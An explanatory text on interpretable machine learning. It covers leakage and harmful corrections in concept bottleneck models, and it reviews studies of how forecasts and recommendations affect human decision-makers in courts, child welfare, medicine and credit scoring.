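Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs using 112 yes-or-no attributes. Knee errors in the table are root mean squared errors on an arthritis scale from 0 to 3.

| Training | Knees, grade | Knees, features | Birds, wrong species | Birds, wrong features |
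|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions less accurate, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by between 2 and 7 percentage points. The loss was much larger in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026), where an ordinary network identified 91.9% of birds and standard concept models identified between 64% and 76%. On a dataset of animals, however, the best concept models came within one percentage point of the ordinary network.

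For the figures marked "probe", Koh and colleagues built an ordinary network and looked for the features afterwards. They used linear probes, simple models that try to read a feature from a network's internal activations. The probes made nearly three times as many errors on bird features as the bottleneck models. Even an accurate probe would not let anyone correct a feature, because knowing which activations indicate a bone spur does not tell an engineer how to change that feature alone. A network that predicted the features alongside its answer had the lowest error of all on the bird task, 16.2%, but it did not use the features to reach the answer, so correcting them would not have changed the answer, as with JD.com's earlier stock system.

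To measure the effect of corrections, the researchers replaced predicted features with true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee features reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The independent model was the most accurate of the three when all ten were corrected, although it had been the least accurate with none corrected. A joint model with a λ of only 0.01 got slightly worse when given true values.

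A model's accuracy before correction was a poor predictor of how much corrections would help. When Koh and colleagues replaced h with a simple linear model, the X-ray models stayed about as accurate but corrections helped less, and they could not explain why. Their bird results are also optimistic because every bird of a species was given the same feature labels, so a full set of true features largely identifies the species. The experiments also assume that somebody knows the true values. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) found that real users benefited only under certain conditions.

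### How leakage turns a true value into a wrong answer

Leakage is information that an intermediate prediction carries beyond the meaning of its label. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when at least two of three features, A, B and C, are present. Each is present half the time, independently of the others, and only A and B have names.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a joint model on a task of this kind. Someone who knows only A and B can reach an AUC of at most 0.875, because the answer depends on C whenever A and B differ. The model reached 0.999 because information about C had got into its scores for A and B.

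The model could have done this by giving A one of four scores:

| A | C | Score for A |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.9 |
| Present | Absent | 0.6 |
| Absent | Present | 0.4 |
| Absent | Absent | 0.1 |

The score is always on the correct side of 0.5, so an auditor would find that the model is never wrong about A. The final step can also use the score to work out C. It gets every case right by answering "yes" when the score is above 0.25 if B is present, and only when the score is above 0.75 if B is absent.

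When A is present and B and C are absent, the score for A is 0.6 and the answer is "no", which is correct. If a person then confirms that A is present, its score is set to 1. That is above 0.75, so the answer changes to "yes", which is wrong. Over all eight combinations of features, setting A to its true value raises the error rate from zero to 25%, even though the model had never been wrong about A.

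*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024) measures leakage as the information the scores give about the answer once the true features are known. Here, the true values of A and B determine the answer half the time and otherwise leave two equally likely answers, so the average remaining uncertainty is half a bit. The scores remove all of it, so the leakage is half a bit.

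The problem arises because the final step learned during training to use the extra information in the forecasts. An explicit decision rule, such as the newsvendor formula, isn't trained on the forecasts, so it can't learn to depend on that information. But forecasts trained through such a rule can still contain errors that offset one another, and removing one of those errors can make the decision worse. This is how clipping a price forecast worsened a battery's trades.

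### Preventing and detecting leakage

Training the features separately does not prevent leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten fours and fives, then trained a second to tell odd digits from even ones using the first network's two scores. The second network's data contained no fours or fives, so the true features were always "no" and should have given 50% accuracy. It reached 69% because the scores also contain information about a digit's shape. A digit that looks somewhat like a four gets a higher score for "four" than one that looks nothing like it.

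Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of this information. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the digit test in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* and got 67% accuracy with scores and 51% with rounded values. But rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In one of their artificial datasets, an ambiguous feature was itself a clue to the answer, and rounding cut accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%. They brought accuracy back to 95.2% by switching off random parts of the network, rounding each resulting prediction and averaging the results. Rounding also doesn't fully solve the problem, since Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no features can reveal a surprising amount about the input.

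Galliamov and colleagues instead add a training penalty for information the features carry about the input. On the bird data, this raised a joint model's accuracy from 70.8% to as much as 72.7%. They also report less leakage and more effective corrections.

Leakage is hard to notice because it does not make the model less accurate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training one simple classifier on the true features and another on the predicted ones. If the second classifier does better, the predictions contain information beyond the features they are named after. In the three-feature example, a classifier can reach 75% accuracy with the true values of A and B, and 100% with the scores.

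### Corrections that raised error

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared the training schemes more widely and found that corrections generally helped independently trained models most. They also found that halving the error on the birds took 43 corrections when they chose features at random, but 12 when they started with the features whose predictions were most uncertain.

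On a dataset of skin images, however, corrections raised the average error of the sequential and joint models, whichever features the researchers corrected first. They suspect that the dataset has too few named features and that the models compensated by using leaked information. Correcting every feature brought the error to zero on the bird images but left it at around 29% on the skin images, so the named skin features leave out much of what the answer depends on.

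The way engineers record corrections can also increase error. When part of a bird is out of view, engineers often mark the features of that part as absent. Shin and colleagues did this for birds whose features the model had already predicted perfectly, and the error rose to more than seven times its original level. People who make corrections therefore need a "cannot tell" option that leaves the prediction unchanged.

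Giving all members of a species the same labels causes a different problem. Most black terns in the photographs have black underparts, but a few have white ones. If the model is trained with all of them labeled as black, it may identify a white-bellied tern correctly only when it wrongly predicts black underparts. Correcting that prediction to white can then make the model name the wrong species.

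### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that designers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. Named features rarely capture everything relevant to an answer, so a model restricted to them will often be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga trained models on the birds with only 22 named features. An independent model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a hybrid model, which also passed 500 unlabelled numbers to its final step, identified 73.3%. The hybrid model predicted the named features almost as well as the independent one and responded to corrections.

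He concedes that some leaky models almost stop responding to corrections when features are missing. To address this, he adds to the training loss the error of the final answer when every named feature has its true value. This teaches the final step to use true values together with the unlabelled information. For each species, the hybrid trained this way shared on average 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs with the independent model, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared 2.0.

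He calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions:

- **Sufficiency.** The unlabelled part of the model keeps everything the input reveals about the answer beyond the named features.
- **Localisation.** The information that each named feature adds about the answer is in the component that a correction replaces.

In the three-feature example, the model could store C in a separate, unlabelled component so that the score for A describes only A. It would then answer every case correctly before and after a correction. The original model goes wrong because it stores C in the same number that a correction overwrites.

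This is a good argument against banning leakage outright, but the hybrid's extra 26 points of accuracy depend on 500 numbers that nobody can check or correct. Naming more features is an alternative where labeling them is practical. With all 112 features, the independent model of Koh and colleagues identified 76% of the birds, although the two experiments are not exactly comparable. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) found that when inputs differ from the training data, leaked information can stop corrections from improving accuracy as they should.

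### Harm from correcting a few features

A model may have hundreds of features, and a busy person will check only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, a paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote, study what happens then. For a set S of features, they define harm as follows:

```
R(S)     =  average loss after setting the features in S to their true values
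            and leaving everything else as predicted
harm(S)  =  R(S) − R(no corrections)
```

A set of corrections is harmful if this number is positive. The definition concerns averages, so corrections can be harmless overall and still make individual cases worse.

Their theorem shows that harm can be arbitrarily large even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as desired. In a version of their construction, the right answer is A + 10C, where A and C are each 0 or 1 and only A is labelled. The unlabelled component stores whether C equals the model's prediction of A, rather than C itself.

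| | A | Unlabelled component | Inferred C | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | | 0 | 1 |
| Model's prediction | 0 | Same | 0 | 0 |
| After correcting A | 1 | Same | 1 | 11 |

The model is wrong about A, so its answer is off by 1. Correcting A changes what "same" implies about C, and the answer is then off by 10. If the model is wrong about A in 5% of cases, corrections raise the average squared error from 0.05 to 5. Always guessing the average answer would give an average squared error of about 25, so the corrected model is still of some use, even though its error is a hundred times larger. The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because the harm can grow without limit only if the scale of the answers grows too.

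This example has only one named feature, so training on fully corrected cases would expose the problem. With several features it may not. Suppose the right answer is A − B, and a model predicts both quantities 3 too high:

| Corrected | Error in A | Error in B | Error in A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| A only | 0 | +3 | −3 |
| B only | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Espinosa Zarlenga's extra term measures the error only in the last row, and the ordinary loss on the answer measures it only in the first. Both errors are zero, so neither term trains the model to avoid the error that appears when a person corrects only A. This error does not come from leakage, so removing leakage would not help.

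Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic penalty to deal with the rows in between:

```
monotonic penalty  =  average of max(0, loss after one more correction

− loss before it)
```

At each training step, they randomly choose how many features to correct, which ones, and which to correct next. The penalty is zero if the additional correction doesn't raise the loss. They let the penalty change the unlabelled component and the final step but not the feature predictions, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making those predictions less accurate.

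They tested this on the birds with 80 sets of 50 features, correcting the features in 512 random orders. Without either safeguard, correcting all 50 features raised the average loss by 0.0198. After training on fully corrected cases, correcting them all lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was still above its starting level at some point. Adding the monotonic penalty reduced that share to 51.4%, and the largest rise in loss along the way fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Accuracy stayed at about 78% throughout.

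The penalty thus made harm much smaller, but harm was still not rare. The feature predictions were also somewhat less accurate with the safeguards. Their mean squared error was 0.141 with neither safeguard, 0.156 with fully corrected cases alone, and 0.146 with both. Harm was more common when the named features left out more of what mattered. Correcting features in random order may also not reflect what people do, since they tend to correct the features that look wrong or seem important.

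### An acceptance test for corrections

The same procedure can serve as a test before deployment, and it works for any system with intermediate predictions, including one that chooses actions.

1. Collect cases that played no part in training and for which the true intermediate values are known.
2. Choose a random order of features and replace the predictions with true values one at a time, using the same software that people will use.
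3. After each replacement, recompute the final output and its average loss. For a system that chooses actions, the loss should be the cost of the action.
4. Repeat with many orders. The system passes if the loss never rises by more than chance would explain.

With five features there are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of corrections, so engineers can test them all. With 50 there are about 10¹⁵, so they have to test a sample. They should also test the orders in which people are likely to make corrections, such as starting with the most uncertain predictions, and repeat the test on data from a new place or period.

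Some corrections will look harmful by chance. Testing 512 orders of 50 corrections involves up to 25,600 steps, and if corrections made no difference, a 5% significance test would still flag roughly 1,280 of those steps as harmful. Engineers can search for the worst sets of corrections in half the cases and retest those sets on the other half. The retest is necessary because the worst of many noisy results usually looks worse than it is.

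Forecasts that depend on the action are harder to test, because nobody learns the true values for the actions not taken. Engineers can run the test in a simulator, or use group averages from a randomised trial as the replacement values.

A pass does not show that corrections are useful. Applied to three models of the A, B and C task, the test gives these error rates:

| Corrected | C hidden in the score for A | No information about C | C stored separately |
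|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| A only | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| B only | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| A and B | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Result | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The model with no information about C passes, although it is never more accurate than the one that fails. A network that ignores its named features would also pass, because correcting them could not change its output. Engineers should therefore also check how low the loss is before any corrections, and whether correcting wrong predictions reduces it enough to be worth a person's time.

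## Showing forecasts to the people who decide

A person can correct a forecast only if she notices it is wrong. In many systems, that person also makes the final decision. For example, a judge reads a risk score and sets bail, or a social worker reads one and decides whether to visit a family. The designer can show her a forecast, such as a 30% chance of rearrest, or a recommendation, such as release. A forecast leaves her to weigh the consequences, and designers hope this will lead her to look at the case more closely and catch more of the system's mistakes.

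The main danger of showing forecasts to decision-makers is automation bias, the tendency to follow a system's output even when available information shows it is wrong. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors who saw a wrong AI label gave the wrong answer 66% of the time, and online workers did so 75.5% of the time. People who saw no AI output made significantly fewer of these errors.

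People can also reject output that is right. When there are two options, both habits affect the accuracy of the final decision:

```
accuracy  =  a × (share of right advice followed)
             + (1 − a) × (share of wrong advice rejected)
```

Here a is the share of cases in which the system's advice is right. Suppose it is right in 900 of 1,000 cases, and staff reject 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations but also 90 of the 900 right ones. They catch most of the errors but still make 40 + 90 = 130 wrong decisions, 30 more than if they had followed every recommendation.

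### Risk flags in a mental-health emergency

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants each read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline about men in a mental-health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. Whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim, varied at random.

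One group decided without AI. The other four saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create this bias. Some participants saw a recommendation to call the police or send medical help. Others saw a flag for risk of violence when the model would have recommended the police, and no flag when it would have recommended medical help.

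The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, compared with a Caucasian man or a man whose religion the summary did not mention. An odds ratio of 1.54 would raise a 30% chance of a police call to about 40%.

| | No AI | Biased recommendation | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, African-American man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians, Muslim man | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts, African-American man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
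| Non-experts, Muslim man | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

All four ratios for biased recommendations are statistically significant and none of the others are, but this does not show that flags and recommendations differ. A direct comparison using the published confidence intervals gives a significant difference for Muslim men (p of about 0.03 for clinicians and 0.003 for non-experts) but not for African-American men (p of about 0.25 and 0.07).

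The evidence that people follow flags less often is stronger. When the biased model recommended calling the police, the odds of a police call increased by a factor of 2.8 among clinicians and 3.8 among non-experts, but its flags had no detectable effect on either group. Non-experts did not detectably respond to the unbiased model's flags either, so they may have avoided the bias by ignoring the flags. Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags, with an odds ratio of 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians found the biased model's frequent warnings unreasonable.

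The experiment measured disparities between groups of men, not how many wrong decisions people made. The flag also gave no probability, and participants saw it for only some calls, whereas they saw a recommendation for every call. The result is good evidence that wording affects how much people defer to a model, but weaker evidence about numerical forecasts.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

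Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible maltreatment to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, which forecast how likely the children were to be reported again or removed from their homes. The county later discovered that a glitch had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the scores the workers saw were wrong.

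*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the displayed scores with the ones the model should have given, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile, because more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in the same score range.

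Workers were less successful at correcting for scores that were too high, and did so clearly only at the top of the scale. There the tool also gave a recommendation, marking the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip one. They investigated 66% of the reports marked this way and 57% of those marked by mistake.

They took some account of the tool. They investigated 58% of the highest-risk reports before its introduction and 71% afterwards.

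The workers had more than the score to go on. They heard the call and could look up the family in the county's records, which still held the correct values for the model's faulty inputs. They had also learned to make these decisions before there was a score. The tool did not explain its scores or display its inputs. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that displaying the inputs might have helped workers notice the glitch, but might also have discouraged them from checking the original records.

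Workers could make up for a faulty score without noticing the fault, as long as they gave some weight to the call and the records. The study is retrospective and has no group that saw a different display, so it can't establish whether a forecast works better than a recommendation. It does show that experienced staff can compensate for wrong forecasts when they have a separate source of evidence.

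### Showing forecasts together with advice

If forecasts make people more careful, adding them to a recommendation might help people spot bad advice. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) tested this in a pilot study with 121 people recruited online, who did not need lending expertise. Each person decided on 12 loan applications with an AI recommendation that was right for eight and wrong for four. One group saw only the recommendation. A second also saw the expected financial return of each option, and a third saw which features most influenced the model.

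People followed wrong advice 62.0% of the time when they saw only the recommendation and 70.9% when they also saw the predicted returns. With so few participants, this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14). Participants who saw predicted returns also tended to follow right advice more often. Overall accuracy was about 66% in every group, close to the 66.7% that people would have achieved by always following the AI. Most of the extra reliance occurred when the AI forecast a loss, which may have frightened people away from good loans.

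The model in this study recommended whichever option had the higher predicted return, so the forecasts always supported the advice. If a wrong forecast leads to a wrong recommendation, seeing the forecast gives people no new reason to doubt the recommendation unless they can judge the forecast themselves.

People can also make better decisions when they see recommendations. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 35 emergency-care providers from six health systems on 12 simulated cases of injured children, in which they had to decide quickly whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had no AI support in three cases and a display summarizing the patient's condition in another three. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk forecast and a recommendation at the end. Three-quarters of the recommendations were right.

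| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vs no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary, forecast and recommendation vs no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary, forecast and recommendation vs summary | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the middle result is statistically significant. Because one condition combined the forecast and the recommendation, the experiment can't separate their effects, and the recommendations may not explain most of the gain. In 134 of the 408 decisions in that condition, providers moved on before the recommendation appeared. In only 16 decisions, they switched from a wrong answer to a right one after seeing it. The answers they settled on before it appeared were more accurate than answers given at the same stage without AI (64% compared with 56%). If providers had been relying on the recommendations, wrong ones should have lowered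 accuracy, but the experiment detected no such drop.

None of these experiments gave one group a numerical forecast and another only a recommendation, then counted how many of the system's errors each group caught. The claim that people catch more errors with forecasts is therefore plausible but hasn't been tested directly.

### How much evidence people require

A recommendation can change how people decide without changing how often they are right. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people in the UK whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI help. Three groups saw recommendations from a system that was right 70% of the time, either alone or with additional material. A fifth group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

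Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Benk and Miller then used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two cases apart from the amount of evidence she requires before saying yes. With H for the share of real themes that she accepts, F for the share of false themes that she accepts, and Z for the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, the two measures are:

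```
sensitivity:  d′  =  Z(H) − Z(F)
threshold:    c   =  −½ [ Z(H) + Z(F) ]
```

Suppose two analysts look for suspects in files, half of which contain a real match.

| | Real matches accepted | False matches accepted | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious analyst | 60% | 20% | 70% | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| Hasty analyst | 80% | 40% | 70% | 1.09 | −0.29 |

They are equally accurate and equally good at telling matches apart, but the hasty analyst accuses twice as many innocent people.

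In the experiment, the threshold was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation than with no AI, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with explanations and uncertainty cues. With AI but no recommendation, it was 0.09 lower, which was not statistically significant. People who knew more about the task performed better, but their thresholds shifted just as much.

This shift is a "bias" only if people had the right threshold to begin with. Participants without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, and a lower threshold would be an improvement if missed themes did serious harm. The difference between the plain recommendation and the version without one is also small, about 0.10, with a standard error of perhaps 0.06. People who saw the version without a recommendation were shown evidence rather than a forecast. Still, an overseer who compares two displays only by accuracy could miss a large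 change in the kind of mistakes people make.

A recommendation alone also does not show how confident the system is. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans estimated the probability that people in photographs were over 21. Participants then saw whether an AI assistant rated the person more likely over or under 21, and could revise their estimates.

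Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for these revisions. If the assistant is three times as likely to say "over 21" when it is true as when it is false, someone who started at 50% should move to 75%, while someone who started at 5% should move only to about 14%. Participants instead moved furthest when the assistant contradicted a belief they had been nearly certain of, and the pattern was the same whether or not they knew how accurate the assistant was. Some of this may be sensible, because people who feel certain are often overconfident. But it is a concern for oversight, where the person with the best evidence against a recommendation should be the hardest to move. Nobody in the experiment saw a numerical forecast, so it is unclear whether one would have helped.

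### Courts

Kentucky provides the best field evidence on what a recommendation adds to a forecast. Judges there already had a risk score for each defendant. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides*. In June 2011 a new policy added a recommendation against money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. The scoring method did not change.

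Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared how decisions changed just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Decisions without money bail rose by around 40% among the moderate-risk cases near the line. The policy also required judges to consider the scores, which they had previously done in about 80% of cases. After accounting for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, although judges could have learned hardly anything new about them from the score.

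Albright's explanation is that a recommendation shifts blame away from the judge, who can say she followed official advice if someone she releases commits a crime. A recommendation can therefore change a decision without changing the judge's beliefs about the defendant, which a forecast alone is less likely to do. The study doesn't establish whether the new decisions were better. They may have had little effect on jail populations, since a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that reforms in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. The brief also found that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the tools.

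Randomized trials have tested the Public Safety Assessment, which scores defendants' risks of missing court, being rearrested and being rearrested for a violent crime. Judges receive these scores together with a recommendation, so the trials measure the combined effect of both. In the first trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge saw the scores only for even-numbered cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed the first 1,891 cases and found little overall effect on decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The judge also had a police affidavit and sometimes heard about the defendant's job and family.

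Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, asked whether the tool made the judge more accurate. The difficulty is that nobody knows whether a person who had to post bail would have been rearrested if released without it. Random assignment offers a way around this:

```
error rate  =  P(bail, would not be rearrested) + P(release, rearrested)
            =  P(would not be rearrested)
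               − P(release, not rearrested) + P(release, rearrested)
```

The first term on the second line is unknown, but on average it is the same with and without the tool, so it cancels when researchers subtract one error rate from the other. They can observe the other two terms. When the judge did not have the tool, she released 705 of 943 people without cash bail, of whom 494 were not rearrested and 211 were. When she had it, she released 705 of 948, of whom 503 were not rearrested and 202 were.

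```
without the tool:  (494 − 211) / 943  =  0.300
with the tool:     (503 − 202) / 948  =  0.318
```

By this calculation, the tool lowered the error rate by about 1.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 9 points lower to 6 points higher. The trial found no clear benefit, but it was too small to rule out a useful one. Raji and Liu also note that it involved only one judge.

The judge agreed with the tool's recommendations 5.6 percentage points more often when using it. This was not clearly an improvement, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations alone would have been significantly less accurate than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. The tool tended to recommend bail when it was unnecessary.

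A larger trial in Utah, with 9,855 cases, also found that the tool influenced judges but did not control them. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges required cash bail in 52.7% of all cases decided without the tool's advice, and in 46.1% of those decided with it, even though the tool favored release. Among people the tool would have released, judges released about 20% without its advice and about 28% with it. These judges worked from paper files without a hearing, so they had less independent information than the judge in Wisconsin.

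### Child protection

Results from child protection are better. In *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), teams of social workers decided which of 4,681 reported families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that forecast the risk of a child's removal from home. The tool was optional, but the teams used it for at least 73% of these families. Children in this group had 29% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, a fall of 6 percentage points, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

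The teams achieved this without investigating more of the children with high scores. Their meeting notes show that when they had the score, they paid more attention to the new allegation and to who had custody of the children. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams from piecing together the family's history, which left more time for information the model did not have. The teams had helped to design the tool and knew which information it used.

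*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports another randomized trial, with 4,752 children referred to child protection in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a risk score next to the usual case records arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and fewer children were later referred again. The benefit seems to have come from acting on high scores, so such tools may not usually help through the attention effect that Grimon and Mills found.

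Both trials compared showing a score with showing none, so neither tested whether a recommendation would have worked better or worse. But they show that a forecast without a recommendation can improve real decisions when staff have other information and time to use it.

### When a score is the decision

A forecast can also determine the outcome even when a person is formally in charge. The EU Court of Justice considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender refused a woman a loan after a negative report from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that forecasts whether people will repay. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind the report. The agency told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that lenders made the actual decisions.

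Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them, unless they explicitly consent, a contract requires such a decision, or the law authorizes it. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued in effect that it only made forecasts. The EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to grant or refuse a contract. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, the Court noted that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

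The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection if only the lender's action counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling does not make every credit score a decision, because, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders use the scores. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to the German court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether an exemption in national law allows this kind of scoring.

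SCHUFA supplied a probability, which is what advocates of forecasts want people to see. But if a bank refuses everyone below a fixed score, an employee who confirms each refusal adds nothing. Removing the recommendation from the screen would not help, because the bank's cut-off already determines the outcome.

A low override rate does not prove that reviewers approve forecasts without scrutiny, since careful reviewers would rarely override an excellent forecast. A better test is whether decisions in cases with the same forecast vary with other relevant evidence, as they did in Allegheny County. Managers can also give reviewers past cases in which the forecast used wrong inputs. If reviewers approve those forecasts as readily as others, their approval does not protect against such errors.

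### Choosing what to display

A forecast alone is the better default when people have useful information of their own, or when they reasonably disagree about priorities. It should include a probability, because a flag alone doesn't distinguish a 51% risk from a 99% risk. *First Impressions* (2026) cites earlier work in which showing a model's confidence helped people decide when to trust its estimates of house prices. For a decision meant to change the outcome, such as whether to require bail, the display should also give a forecast for each option.

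Some users want advice as well as a forecast. In interviews with Mastrianni and colleagues, some emergency physicians said risk levels were hard to interpret without a recommendation. Advice makes sense when there is little time, the organization has agreed on its priorities, and tests show that the recommendations are more accurate than the users' own judgments. The display should then state the threshold behind the advice, for example "transfusion recommended above 40% risk", so that a doctor who disagrees can tell whether she is disputing the forecast or the threshold.

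The order of display also matters, and designers can ask people for their own estimate before showing them the system's output. Mastrianni and colleagues cite studies in which such delays made people less likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, so the method helps only if it prevents more agreement with wrong recommendations than with right ones. They also cite a study that found that, under time pressure, showing advice first saved time at similar accuracy. Recording an estimate first does not stop people from deferring to the system. Participants in the study by Kovach and colleagues recorded theirs first and still changed them most when they had been most certain. The practical benefit is a record of what the person believed before the system influenced her.

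Independent information probably matters more than wording. Staff should be able to open the original records, not just the system's summary, and they need enough time to do so. The display should list what the forecast includes and what it leaves out. Otherwise a judge may count a criminal record twice, once in the score and again when she reads the file. Designers should also limit the number of warnings. Raji and Liu argue that people with limited capacity respond less as the share of high-risk predictions grows.

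Finally, the system should log every decision, including those that agree with it. A useful entry contains the person's first estimate, the forecast and any advice, the final action, a short reason for it, and the outcome once it is known. If staff have to justify only their overrides, agreeing becomes the safer choice, much as official advice seems to have protected judges in Kentucky. Several of the emergency-care providers already feared legal consequences if they ignored a recommendation.

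Counting "successful" overrides can mislead, because the log can't record what would have happened under the other action. An organization can test whether the display improves decisions by running a cluster-randomized trial, in which some teams get the display and others don't. That way, nobody has to switch between seeing the scores and not seeing them, as the judge in Dane County had to.

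## Building agents with a separate world model

A robot or software agent takes many actions in a row, and each action changes the situation for the next, so the agent needs forecasts of what would follow each action. A world model makes these forecasts. In a modular agent, the world model, the objective and the planner are separate parts with defined inputs and outputs, whereas a monolithic agent is a single network and any forecasts it makes are internal.

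Zhu (2026) notes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that researchers use "world model" for everything from learned simulators to video generators, and that some apply it to policies that capture the world only implicitly. An overseer therefore has to ask what a particular model predicts and in what form.

### Three designs

Consider a hospital robot that can deliver medicine by lift or along a corridor. The lift takes 9 minutes. The corridor takes 4 minutes when it is clear and 12 when a trolley blocks it, which happens half the time. A planner with a readable world model works in four steps:

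1. It describes the current situation in named quantities, such as the robot's position.
2. For each sequence of actions it considers, the world model forecasts the situations that would follow.
3. The objective, here the average delivery time, turns the forecasts into a score.
4. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again.

The trip by corridor takes an average of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 minutes, so the robot takes the corridor. A nurse who can see a trolley blocking the corridor changes the probability of a blockage to 100%. The average rises to 12 minutes, so the robot takes the lift.

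MuZero, a DeepMind system, also plans with a learned model, but people cannot read the states its model predicts. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes the model's three parts. The first turns the agent's observations into a hidden state, which is a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The third takes a hidden state and returns a value (the predicted total of future rewards) and a probability for each next action.

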